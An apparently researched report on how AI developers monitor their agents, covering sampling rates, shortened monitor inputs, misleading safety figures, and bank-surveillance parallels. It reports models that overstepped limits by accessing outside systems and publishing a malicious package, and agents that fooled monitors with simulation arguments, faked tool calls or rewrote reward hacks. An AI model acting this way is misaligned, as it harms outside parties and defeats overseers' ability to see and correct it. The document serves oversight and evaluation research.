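In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. METR had just spent three weeks testing part of that monitoring and had found several weaknesses, including a bug that left some agents' calls unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than a day. In October METR reviewed the part of the August report that deals with misaligned models. It agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards. It noted areas with reduced coverage, easy ways to switch monitoring off, and human review that came days late.

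### Incidents on the traffic sampled at 0.2%

Both ai.rud.is and Diario TI report that Anthropic's cyber incidents took place on the traffic it samples at 0.2%, but they differ somewhat on which incidents these were. According to ai.rud.is, they were the ones that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk, a change the blog links mainly to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Diario TI refers to Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations, which is more plausible because the sampling rates apply to Anthropic's internal traffic.

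noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during those evaluations. Each model was instructed to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target and told that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the monitor had many actions to sample.

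Anthropic had also switched off the cyber safeguards it ships with released models, which is standard in evaluations of this kind. It later found that its cyber classifiers would have stopped the three main incidents within the first 7,000 tokens. Anthropic had therefore chosen to run without blocking, but the open connection was a mistake. It has not publicly explained the 0.2%.

### A monitor that read the model's reasoning

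Sampling was only part of the problem. When Anthropic ran its after-the-fact monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Throughout the session the model had produced arguments that it was inside a simulation, which seem to have led the monitor to treat its actions as unable to hurt anyone. Diario TI attributes this finding to METR, and noze attributes it to Anthropic's own assessment. Both give the same figures, and METR may have repeated Anthropic's.

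The sampling rate and the flag rate together determine how likely the monitor is to raise an alarm. Noze reports that the model recognised the systems as real in three of its actions, or 1%, so the session had roughly 300 actions. The table shows the chance of at least one flag if Anthropic samples each action independently and the monitor judges each one independently.

| Share of actions sampled | Monitor flags 1% of the actions it reads | Monitor flags 50% |
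|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 26% |
| 25% | 53% | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 95% | Almost 100% |

At the 0.2% rate, removing the reasoning helps a lot but still leaves about a three in four chance of missing the whole session. A 25% rate with the reasoning left in would do better. The real chances of detection are probably lower throughout the table, because a monitor misled once by the model's explanation is likely to be misled again. If Anthropic samples whole sessions instead of single actions, even a perfect monitor has a 0.2% chance of catching this session.

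This result resembles Anthropic's finding that auto mode's classifier worked better when it didn't read the agent's prose. Noze concludes that a model's stated reasoning can't be a monitor's main input, but one session is too little evidence for that. Nobody has published how many harmless actions the monitor would flag if it didn't read the reasoning, and a monitor that also flagged half of the harmless actions would be useless. In the sabotage experiments by Arike, Moreno and colleagues, monitors that read only actions did worst in most tests.

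Auto mode's classifier, which isn't given the agent's reasoning, also had mixed results on these incidents. The share of actions it would have stopped was 66% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 4.7. For an internal research model the share was only 7%, because that session looked so much like a normal exercise. Withholding the reasoning can prevent an agent from persuading the monitor, but it doesn't help when the actions themselves look ordinary.

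The way a model receives evidence can matter as much as the amount. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The copy in the session had made that judgment for 1% of its actions. A deployer could try something similar by asking a fresh model about single tool results. Each request would be short, but over a whole session the fresh model would read every result once.

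### Contractor traffic without bioweapon classifiers

The largest gap in the August report came from a wrong setting, not from sampling. Until April 2026, the setting kept Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers from reading the 133 million contractor exchanges mentioned in the first section. The gap covered all traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web and ai.rud.is give the same dates, scale and cause, but both rely on Anthropic's report, so they confirm what Anthropic disclosed without showing that the disclosure is complete.

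About 50,000 contractors had this access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic kept transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. A classifier based on its Sonnet 5 model flagged 62 transcripts that weren't deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a bioweapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. This argument is weaker evidence than the search, because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, enough to allow repeated interaction. The search, however, depends on how well a classifier recognises this kind of misuse.

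This gap lasted eleven months, which could have happened without anyone deciding to save money. But the missing classifiers did reduce Anthropic's computing use, and people don't complain when a control that would have blocked them stops running. A simple count of the exchanges each classifier had read would have shown zero for the whole platform.

### Searching past transcripts

When live monitoring misses something, a developer can search old transcripts, at a cost that depends on how much of them a model has to read. Anthropic's search for cyber incidents began with 141,006 evaluation runs. The search method left some transcripts out, and a fourth incident was discovered in August only while Anthropic was gathering material for METR.

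Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A cheap filter looked for internet and web addresses and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude reread. The search found no further incidents as serious as the four. If the average transcript had 20,000 tokens and reading cost $1 per million tokens, Claude's part would have cost $184,000, compared with $9.6 million for reading everything. The length and price are invented, but the ratio of the costs depends only on the share selected, provided that the selected transcripts are of typical length.

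The filter suited this search because an agent that attacks an outside system will normally leave an address in the transcript. It would be much less useful for finding an agent that quietly writes bad code. A developer looking for all kinds of harm at once would have to pay for something closer to a full reading.

A late search can't undo the harm. According to Diario TI, a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. A search also can't find what nobody recorded. When the unlogged agent described earlier deleted a large number of computing jobs, Anthropic concluded that the agent had probably meant to delete only its own, but had no record to confirm this.

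### Cost as a reason for the gaps

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that cost determined a sampling rate. The gaps that they or the reviewers have explained had other causes: a wrong setting, a bug, an incomplete checking schedule, customers' privacy terms, and too many false alarms.

The coverage rates in Anthropic's table look like those of a company with a limited budget. Where the monitor reads only outputs, it covers all the traffic from common agent software. Where it also reads prompts, which are usually far longer, the highest rate is 25%. For calls with a 50,000-token prompt and a 500-token output, reading only the output of every call costs about as much as reading both the prompt and the output of 1% of them. Raising the rate from 0.2% to 25% would multiply the cost of monitoring that traffic by 125. But limited staff time for reviewing flags could lead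 to the same rates, so the table alone doesn't show that budget is the reason.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind proposed judging its monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. It reported that a prototype had reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks but did not give the total number of tasks, so readers cannot calculate what share was reviewed. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

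Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved a lot of computing capacity to alignment research and to its new monitoring systems, in remarks quoted on the blog thezvi. Monitors run on the same kind of chips as training, so a developer that monitors more has less capacity left for training. OpenAI accepted this tradeoff after its agents had broken into another company. That fits the model of a deployer that bears part of the loss, in which spending on monitoring rises with the expected loss. It doesn't show that cost had limited OpenAI's coverage before July, because the company may not have thought that its evaluations needed a monitor.

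## Why reported safety figures can miss a shortened input

A deployer that halves its monitor's input to save money can keep publishing the same kinds of safety figures, and most of them will hardly change. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) lists three figures that Google DeepMind uses to judge its own monitoring: coverage ("the fraction of traffic monitored"), recall, and response time. Deployers can also count false alarms, flags and confirmed incidents. These six figures can all be correct and still mislead readers about how much harm the monitor misses.

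### One cut and its effect on each figure

Suppose a deployer runs 10,000 sessions a month, 20 of them harmful, and each session is 100,000 tokens long. Each harmful session contains one piece of evidence, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the session. The monitor runs once, at the end of each session. It catches 90% of the evidence it reads and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. The deployer then limits the monitor to the last 50,000 tokens.

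If the monitor reads a share q of each session, it catches 18q harmful sessions on average, and the total number of flags is

flags = 99.8 + 18q

The 99.8 is 1% of the 9,980 harmless sessions. The last row of the table assumes that each session takes two hours.

| Figure | Whole session | Last half only |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 90% | 45% |
| Recall on test transcripts of 20,000 tokens | 90% | 90% |
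| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Traffic coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Flags | 118 | 109 |
| Confirmed incidents | 18 | 9 |
| Average time from harm to flag | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

The deployer can't see the first row because it doesn't know that 20 sessions were harmful. Of the figures it can see, only the fall in confirmed incidents might worry anyone, but fewer incidents looks like good news.

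The example is simpler than real monitoring. Some monitors do better with less to read, which Arike and colleagues call the less-is-more effect. Shortening the input to such a monitor might cut its recall by less than half, or even raise it. The same figures would show a gain just as poorly.

### Recall on test transcripts

A length limit does not affect transcripts shorter than the limit. If a deployer kept only the last 100,000 tokens, its monitor would miss the first four fifths of a 500,000-token coding session, but the monitor's score on most test collections would stay the same.

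A test can also give the monitor types of content that it doesn't receive in use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that monitors caught 52% of cases on average without the agent's written reasoning and 80% with it. A deployer that tested its monitor with the reasoning and then ran it without could report the higher figure. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. If the monitor gets more content in the test than in use, that decision will probably be too lenient.

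Easy tests can also miss a shortened input. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to slip sabotage into OpenAI's code, but OpenAI called the task "unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways", as quoted by miclchen in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. A deployer could probably cut a good deal of the monitor's input before that score fell.

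OpenAI also publishes a monitorability score in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The score measures how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can read of the model's working. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for GPT-5.4 with a test monitor that reads only the written reasoning. Because such a score describes the model under test conditions, it would stay the same if OpenAI halved the input of the monitors on its own traffic.

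Work by Guan and colleagues also shows that a recall figure can easily mislead when there are few real cases. During one training run, monitors seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging, which is deliberately poor performance. But many of the wrong answers counted as sandbagging were ordinary mistakes, so there was no sandbagging in them to detect. Guan and colleagues now filter out such cases more strictly, and for some types of test they report no score if there are fewer than three positive cases.

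### Measures that ignore timing

Most measures of recall count a flag raised at any point in the session. Pramod and colleagues also used an interval metric, which counts a harmful session as caught only if the monitor's first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and its completion of the harmful goal. The table compares two of their monitors, which used the same model to judge the agent's actions. One read only the current message, and the other read everything so far. Both recall and the interval metric were measured with at most 10% false positives.

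| Attack and measure | Current message only | Everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Split-up harmful task: AUC | 0.904 | 0.952 |
| Split-up harmful task: recall | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Split-up harmful task: first flag in the interval | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Prompt injection: AUC | 0.921 | 0.985 |
| Prompt injection: recall | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| Prompt injection: first flag in the interval | 62.4% | 94.9% |

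On prompt injections, reading only the current message lowers AUC by 0.06, recall by 18 percentage points and the interval metric by 33 points. A deployer that reported only AUC could call this a minor loss. On split-up tasks, though, recall falls by more than the interval metric does, so the interval metric isn't always the most sensitive to a shortened input.

The study by Pramod and colleagues shows how much the usual measures overstate how well monitors perform. A third monitor read everything and judged the intent of the whole conversation. It flagged 95.6% of the split-up tasks, but its first flag fell inside the interval in only 16.6%. Even the best monitor reached only about 50%. Nearly all of the difference came from flags that were too early, often on harmless preparatory steps. An early flag can still stop an attack, so the low scores partly reflect a strict definition. When the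 study also accepted flags up to four messages early, the scores of the five monitors tested this way rose by 14 to 27 points. But an early flag may also be a lucky guess. Most of the models tested also flagged 28% to 48% of sessions in which the agent refused the harmful request at the first harmful step.

If a deployer saves money by running its monitor only at the end of each session, the monitor may have excellent recall, but it will score close to zero on the interval metric whenever the agent finishes the harmful task before the session ends.

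### False positives and flags

A deployer can measure its false positive rate quite well. Almost all its sessions are harmless, so it only has to check the flags and divide the number of false ones by the total number of sessions. In the example the rate stays at 1%, but shortening the input could also lower it. If false alarms come evenly from all parts of a session, a monitor that reads half as much wrongly flags about 0.5% of harmless sessions, and total flags fall from 118 to 59. Yang and colleagues found that monitors became more suspicious of harmless sessions as the sessions grew longer, which suggests that this could happen. The deployer could then truthfully report that it had halved its false alarms.

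The rate is still 1%, and the number of flags falls by nine. Chance typically moves a monthly count of this size by about 11, so nobody would notice the drop. Some deployers may also set the monitor's threshold to produce as many flags as their staff have time to check, in which case the number wouldn't change.

The share of flags that turn out to be correct is more informative. It falls from 15% to 8%, which should prompt someone to check what the monitor reads. But a manager could just as well conclude that the monitor had become too sensitive and raise the threshold, which would lower recall further. If false alarms fell by half along with recall, the share would stay at 15% and wouldn't reveal the problem.

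### Coverage counted in sessions

Shah and Flynn don't give a unit for "traffic" in their definition of coverage. In the example, coverage after the cut is 100% if traffic is counted in sessions and 50% if it is counted in tokens. Two companies could therefore use DeepMind's definition and report very different figures. Coverage also depends heavily on which traffic a company includes, as the gap between OpenAI's 99.9% and the outside reviewers' 75% to 94% shows.

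Even a token count covers only what the deployer recorded. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, investigating the attack on Hugging Face, estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' computing environments had reset or shut down early. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the investigators found techniques for faking tool calls, so the recorded commands and outputs no longer matched what the agents had done. A monitor could read every token of such a transcript and still lack evidence of what the agents did.

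### Confirmed incidents and missed ones

Confirmed incidents fall from 18 to 9 because the monitor misses more, but the deployer can easily find another explanation. It may have switched to a newer model in the same month. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events flagged at Google came from agents that misunderstood a task or were too eager to complete it, and a better model might well do this less often. The deployer could also attribute the fall to chance. If the rate of confirmed incidents hadn't changed and there were 27 over the two months, the second month would have nine or fewer about 6% of the time.

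The deployer could check these explanations if it knew what the monitor had missed, but it discovers few of the missed cases. Suppose it learns of one in ten, through a complaint or a damaged system. With the full input, the monitor misses two harmful sessions a month, and the deployer later discovers 0.2 of them on average. After the cut, the monitor misses 11 and the deployer discovers 1.1. If the deployer calculates recall from the cases it knows about, it gets 18 out of 18.2, or 99%, before the cut. Afterwards it gets 9 out of 10.1, or 89%, although true recall is 45%.

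The calculation suggests that a better figure would be a separate count of incidents the deployer discovers by means other than the monitor. These rise from about one every five months to about one a month when the monitor gets worse, though the deployer would still need most of a year to be reasonably sure of the change.

If customers avoid deployers with many confirmed incidents, a deployer that shortens its monitor's input saves money and gains a better reputation, while one that starts reading whole sessions may see its reported incidents double. This is worse than the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because here the measured figure itself improves when the deployer monitors less.

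### Response time

If a monitor runs at the end of a two-hour session and reads all of it, it flags harm between zero and 120 minutes after it happened, 60 minutes on average. If the deployer cuts the input to the last hour, the monitor catches only harm from that hour, and the average falls to 30 minutes. No harm is caught sooner; the average falls because the missed cases, which would have had the slowest responses, no longer have a response time to count. Keeping only the first hour instead would raise the average to 90 minutes with the same loss of recall.

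A deployer could avoid this by reporting what share of all known harmful cases it caught within a set time. Missed planted attacks would then count as failures, because the deployer knows how many it planted.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (Jørgensen and Homewood, 2026), a fellowship report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines whether outsiders can judge AI companies' monitoring of their own agents from what the companies publish. It uses "offline monitoring" to mean reviewing an agent's actions after it has carried them out. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their offline monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. The report concludes that the published results aren't enough to judge how well either company's monitoring works as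 a whole.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. The second number can be lower because later filters can discard a flagged transcript. Charnock and colleagues say Anthropic reports catch rates above 80%. If the monitor flagged 80% of attacks and the filters then discarded a quarter of those, only 60% of attacks would reach a person. Anthropic has also said that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarisation and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it sometimes updates filters without measuring the effect on recall. Summarisation loses text, so Anthropic's published catch rate may be a poor measure of the effect of a shorter summary.

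OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that employees may report only obvious cases. Suppose that 30 of 100 harmful transcripts are obvious and employees report ten of those. A monitor that catches all 30 obvious transcripts and 20 of the other 70 would flag all ten that employees reported, yet its recall would be 50%.

OpenAI's figure still exposes a cut better than a score on short tests does, because the employees' reports don't depend on what the monitor reads. If employees independently reported four of the 20 harmful sessions in the example, the monitor with the full input would have caught all four about 66% of the time. After the cut, the chance falls to 4%. This assumes that employees notice harm equally often in every part of a session, but they probably pay most attention to an agent's latest work, which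 this cut keeps.

GovAI asks companies to publish four figures and to meet one condition:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the whole monitoring process sends to human review
- the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection
- synthetic attacks that resemble the real attacks they stand for

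Separate coverage figures for each type of deployment could have revealed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its cybersecurity evaluations. They would be less useful for detecting a shortened input, because a company could monitor all of a model's outputs and still leave out the prompts and tool results, as one of Anthropic's monitors does. The second figure would reveal this omission only if the company also met the last condition, using test attacks that are as long as real sessions and have harm in all parts of them. None of the five items covers the share of each session that the monitor reads.

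### Planted cases at realistic lengths

A deployer can measure recall directly by planting harmful sessions in its own traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. The planted sessions have to pass through the same truncation and summarisation as real ones, and the harm has to appear at different points across the sessions.

Large cuts are easy to detect this way. Suppose the deployer in the example plants 20 cases a month and investigates if the monitor catches fewer than 15. With the full input, this would cause a needless investigation in about 1% of months. After the cut, the monitor would have less than a 1% chance of catching 15 or more. Detecting a smaller cut takes many more cases. If the monitor lost only a tenth of each session, its recall would fall from 90% to 81%, and the deployer would need roughly 90 planted cases to have a good chance of noticing.

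Reading 20 extra sessions adds 0.2% to the monitoring bill. Writing them costs more, though testers can insert a harmful step into a real harmless session, as Martin and Roger did. Someone outside the team that runs the monitor should choose where the harmful step goes, because the team may unintentionally put it in the part that the monitor still reads.

Planted cases test a monitor only on the kinds of harm the testers thought of. When Anthropic tested the monitoring of its training runs on known reward hacks, which are ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly, the monitors reliably detected about 90% of them. Anthropic then had a model repeatedly rewrite detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of these hacks fell below the severity threshold. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial. Even so, a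 high score on familiar attacks is weak evidence that a monitor will catch an attacker who can study it.

### Full rereading of a random sample

To find out what real harm looks like, which planted cases can't show, a deployer can run the monitor on the full text of randomly chosen sessions and compare the results with those from the shortened input. If cost is proportional to the text read, the cut in the example saves the cost of 5,000 full readings a month, and rereading 1,000 random sessions uses up a fifth of that saving.

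The deployer wouldn't learn much from the sample because harm is so rare in its traffic. The sample would contain two harmful sessions a month on average, and none in about one month out of eight. Full rereading would catch about one case a month that the shortened input had missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A deployer with a million sessions a month and the same rate of harm could reread 1% of them for about 2% more than it already spends on monitoring. It would catch about 18 harmful sessions in the sample, of which the monitor would have flagged only nine from the shortened input.

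Rereading also misses harm that the monitor doesn't recognise even when it has the full text. The long-transcript experiments suggest that this will happen often in very long sessions, so comparing results from the shortened input with those from a full rereading may make the shortening look less harmful than it is. A person or a stronger model could reread some of the sample, but this would cost more.

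### Reviews after an incident

An outside investigation can trace a missed case back to what the monitor received, but this can take considerable time and money. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, going through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The AI analysis alone cost about $400,000 in API credits, according to Charnock and colleagues, and the AI agents that did much of it were often unreliable.

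A deployer whose monitoring saves it $5,000 a month won't pay for anything like this, and few incidents would justify it. A small review would be much cheaper if the deployer kept a copy of each monitor input, or at least a record of which parts of the transcript it contained. Otherwise, reviewers may find the evidence in the full transcript but can't tell whether the monitor overlooked it or never received it. Reviews also start only after somebody discovers harm, so they can explain one failure in detail without showing how many similar cases nobody noticed.

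### Which figures each principal sees

The people best able to notice a shortened input are usually those who shortened it. The table describes a deployer that publishes some figures but hasn't agreed to give outsiders more.

| Who | What they see | What the cut looks like to them |
|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the monitor | All the figures, and how many tokens the monitor reads | A shorter input |
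| Deployer's management | The bill, flags, confirmed incidents and response times | Lower costs and fewer incidents |
| Model's developer, if a separate company | Its own monitors' results | Nothing, unless its own monitors catch what the deployer misses |
| Users and customers | Published coverage and test recall | No change |
| Regulator | Published figures and anything it has the power to request | No change, unless it asks what the monitor reads |

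Charnock and colleagues propose giving outsiders much the same information as the team that runs the monitor has. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They could run test traffic through the live monitors, check the company's reported catch rates and examine which parts of sample transcripts the monitors read. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

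The terms would still determine what reaches users and regulators. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's account of the Hugging Face attack, except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with narrower rights to remove material and a statement of whether any removal affects the conclusions. They also want continuous assessments, because companies change their monitoring often. In the example, an evaluator who checked the monitor in March would have found 90% recall and could not have known that the deployer would halve the monitor's input in April.

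## Evidence from bank surveillance and pollution audits

Nobody has published an internal document in which an AI deployer gives cost as its reason for shortening a monitor's input, but investigators have obtained comparable documents from a bank. Large American banks use software to search their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. Like a deployer that runs its own monitor, they pay for the software and largely decide which transactions it reads. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the US, and its American parent company pleaded guilty to charges that included failures in this monitoring.

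### What TD Bank's software did not read

Bank monitoring software applies rules, called scenarios, to the transactions it receives. One scenario might raise an alert when a business deposits an unusual amount of cash. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether the bank should investigate further or report the customer to the government.

According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted, the bank's monitoring software never received 92% of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, more than 14.6 billion in all. From about 2011, it left out domestic ACH payments (electronic transfers such as salaries and bill payments), most cheques, and transfers between accounts at the bank.

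The software missed 74% of transactions by value, or about $18.3 trillion. The missed transactions therefore averaged about $1,250, and the monitored ones about $5,000. The bank could have truthfully reported coverage of 8% by number or 26% by value, just as an AI deployer can report coverage by sessions or by tokens. The missed transactions included high-risk ones, and after 2008 the bank never systematically reviewed whether it still made sense to leave the missed transactions out, so the difference in average size is weak evidence that it concentrated on riskier payments.

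Some payments reached the software but had almost no chance of setting off an alert. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged customers who received at least $10,000 or sent at least $9,000 within five days. Zelle payments were limited to $10,000 in 30 days, so a customer would have had to use nearly the whole limit in five days to be flagged. In July 2021 the bank's executives told its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. All of these Zelle payments would have counted as monitored in a measure of traffic coverage.

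### A budget that did not grow

Between 2014 and 2023, senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, which the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US money-laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In a 2019 email, the head of these controls mentioned the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance. Yet he and the official responsible for the US programme took credit in their self-assessments for staying within the flat budget.

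The Department of Justice directly links several decisions about TD Bank's monitor to money. In 2015 the OCC told the bank to monitor its high-risk customers more closely. Staff started work on new scenarios, but executives stopped it in 2016 for lack of resources and again in 2017, partly because of "cost". In August 2019, executives postponed two monitoring projects to save money in the next year's budget, and the bank never completed either. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, reports that when staff asked for a scenario suited to Zelle, managers replied that new scenarios were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

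The flat budget is a better explanation for why the gaps lasted than for how they began. The bank had stopped reading most of these transactions by about 2011, before the period for which the Department of Justice describes the budget rule. According to FinCEN, the bank installed some of its vendor's standard scenarios in 2008 without considering whether they suited its products. That looks more like carelessness than a plan to save money, although careful work would also have cost more.

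Old technology was another cause. The bank stopped changing its scenarios during a software upgrade that it expected to finish in October 2017 but finished in December 2019. It stopped again while it moved to a different system. FinCEN blames these delays largely on underinvestment, but also on bad planning and technical problems.

### The cost of reviewing alerts

TD Bank worried more about the cost of reviewing alerts than the cost of reading transactions. It removed at least nine monitoring scenarios, and almost all its other changes also reduced the number of alerts. The Department of Justice says the bank did this intentionally and that it lowered review costs. For high-risk countries, executives approved only changes that did not increase the number of false alarms. When the bank finally assessed broader monitoring, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff.

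An AI deployer could have the same motive even if reading tokens cost nothing, since Anthropic and OpenAI also have limited staff to review flags. Cheaper tokens could, however, lower the cost of having an AI system investigate flags before a person does.

The bank's staff shortage reduced what its own employees reported. Branch staff could report suspicious customers, but the team that received the reports had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager allowed the team to tell branches not to report certain customers again unless their behaviour changed or continued beyond 60 days. One of these customers was a network that moved about $474 million through the bank. Several branch employees took the instruction to mean that the bank was comfortable with the network's activity.

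### What the missing checks would have caught

Around 2011 the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, planning to adjust and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time a money-laundering group deposited more than $122 million in cash into one account, and the software raised no alerts on it. According to the Department of Justice, one of the missing scenarios would have raised about 161 alerts on this account in 13 months, and another 271 on accounts belonging to the network that branches had been told to stop reporting.

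Numbers like these are rare because most organisations never calculate what a removed check would have caught. An AI deployer could calculate this by doing the full rereading described earlier.

Banks can test a scenario, a rule that flags transactions for review, by examining transactions just below the level that triggers an alert. If many of them turn out to be suspicious, the level is too high. The official responsible for TD Bank's US programme told a committee that the bank tested every scenario this way, but between 2018 and 2022 it tested only one of about 40 because of limited resources and competing priorities.

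### How the gap came to light

People inside the bank knew for years that it wasn't monitoring some transactions. In 2012, staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments, and an executive rejected the idea. In 2017, an internal review found that the bank had no active monitoring of these payments. Another employee raised the lack of ACH and cheque monitoring in 2019 and 2020, again without success.

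Later reviews wrongly listed ACH payments as covered. The software read only international ACH payments, a small part of the total, and nobody had tested which transactions reached it. A manager who read only the reviews would have had no reason to ask about the gap. An AI deployer could make the same mistake by listing an agent as monitored when its monitor receives the user's messages but none of the tool results.

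The bank learned the size of the gap when it compared its old software with the replacement. In summer 2023 a consultant warned that the new system would produce far more alerts, partly because it would read cheques and more types of wire transfer. Over a five-and-a-half-month test period, the new system would have monitored about $1 trillion more in wire transfers than the old one. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference. According to FinCEN, they added no temporary controls and did not inform regulators. The bank began to deal with the problem only after a regulator had learned of it.

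According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), TD Bank agreed to pay about $1.89 billion to settle the criminal case. The bank also settled separately with other agencies. In the loss-sharing model, a company that expects such a penalty has a strong reason to read more. But this penalty came more than a decade after the gap opened, and the bank's previous one, in 2013, was $37.5 million. Executives who had annual budgets to meet may have given little thought to a fine that might never come.

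### JPMorgan's missing orders

JPMorgan's trading surveillance missed nearly all the order messages on one US exchange, though no regulator has blamed cost. Banks use this surveillance to look for market manipulation such as spoofing, in which traders try to move the price by placing orders they intend to cancel. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2024) found that from 2014 to 2021 the bank's system failed to receive billions of order messages from the exchange, more than 99% of the total there. The bank said that most of the missing messages came from three algorithmic trading firms.

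JPMorgan had set up some of its data feeds incorrectly. The bank ran a quarterly check that certain surveillance systems had received complete data, which could have revealed the problem. But it did not apply this check to feeds directly from exchanges, because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. Skipping the test presumably saved some work, but the CFTC gives the mistaken assumption as the reason.

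The bank discovered the gap in 2021 while connecting to a new exchange, and told the CFTC that year. In 2020, it had paid $920 million to settle a spoofing case with the CFTC and had promised better surveillance. The bank says it did not know about the gap when it settled. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, Johnson (2024) wrote that the promised improvements had failed. She also rejected reliance on outside providers as a defence, which would matter to an AI deployer that buys its monitoring from another company.

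The OCC (2024) found gaps in the bank's surveillance on at least 30 trading venues worldwide. Penalties from the OCC, the CFTC and the Federal Reserve totaled at least $448 million, after the CFTC credited payments to the other two regulators. The bank's spokesperson, quoted by Banking Dive, said a review of the missing data found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. If so, the bank missed little by not reading these orders, although it couldn't have known that in advance.

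Regulators responded with requirements on how JPMorgan checks its data. The OCC ordered an independent assessment of the surveillance programme and required the bank to seek the OCC's non-objection before adding new trading venues. The CFTC required a consultant, and its head of enforcement urged other firms to test whether complete data from exchanges reach their surveillance systems. JPMorgan reported in February 2024 that it had improved its venue inventory and data completeness controls, according to Banking Dive. The OCC ended its order in March 2026 without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026). FinCEN ordered a review of data governance at TD Bank to find the root causes of its gaps.

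AI deployers could run a similar completeness check cheaply. If an agent platform recorded 1,000,000 messages last week and the monitor received 930,000, somebody should explain the missing 70,000. The check would find the gap whether an error or a budget decision caused it. But the first count must come from the platform itself. If it comes from a log that already leaves out tool results, the two counts will match even though the monitor never received those results.

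### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The bank cases can't show what would have happened if somebody else had paid for the monitoring, but a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could lose the client.

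The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when in fact 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring auditors who were more honest.

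The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because of cuts by the worst polluters. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile.

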